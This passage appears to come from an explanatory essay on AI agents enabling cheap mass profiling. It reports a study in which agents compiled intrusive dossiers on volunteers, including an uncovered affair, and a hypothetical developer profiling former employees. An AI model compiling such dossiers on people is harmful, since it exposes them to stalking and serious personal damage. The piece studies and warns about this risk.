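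Cost is a large part of what has kept most people private, so cheaper investigations matter even if, as the oldest objection goes, human investigators could already do all this more slowly. Lermen and colleagues partly accept that objection, since their agent used the same clues that a skilled investigator would recognise. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) had agents and professional investigators answer intrusive questions about volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts. The agents did as well at one-eighteenth of the cost, which was $16 instead of nearly $300 according to the Chinese news site ifeng (*AI 已经能开盒所有人*, 2026). With $3,000, the developer could have professionals investigate ten former employees, or have an agent investigate more than 180.

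Paleka and colleagues also had an agent write long dossiers on volunteers, at about $100 each. The 89 people who assessed their own dossiers rated their accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and 27% thought that the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them. One participant learned that the agent had uncovered an affair. A dossier of 12,800 words can contain many false statements and still earn a rating of 8.2, so the rating can't be read as an error rate. The volunteers had agreed to take part, so the study shows what an agent can find out about a known person but doesn't measure how often it can identify an unknown one. A developer who had identified the accountant could then use the same kind of agent to compile a dossier.

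Courts have recognised that the difficulty of finding public information can protect people. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2014 ruling in which the EU's highest court ordered Google to remove a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt from its search results. The notice had always been public, but few people were willing to look through old newspapers to find it.
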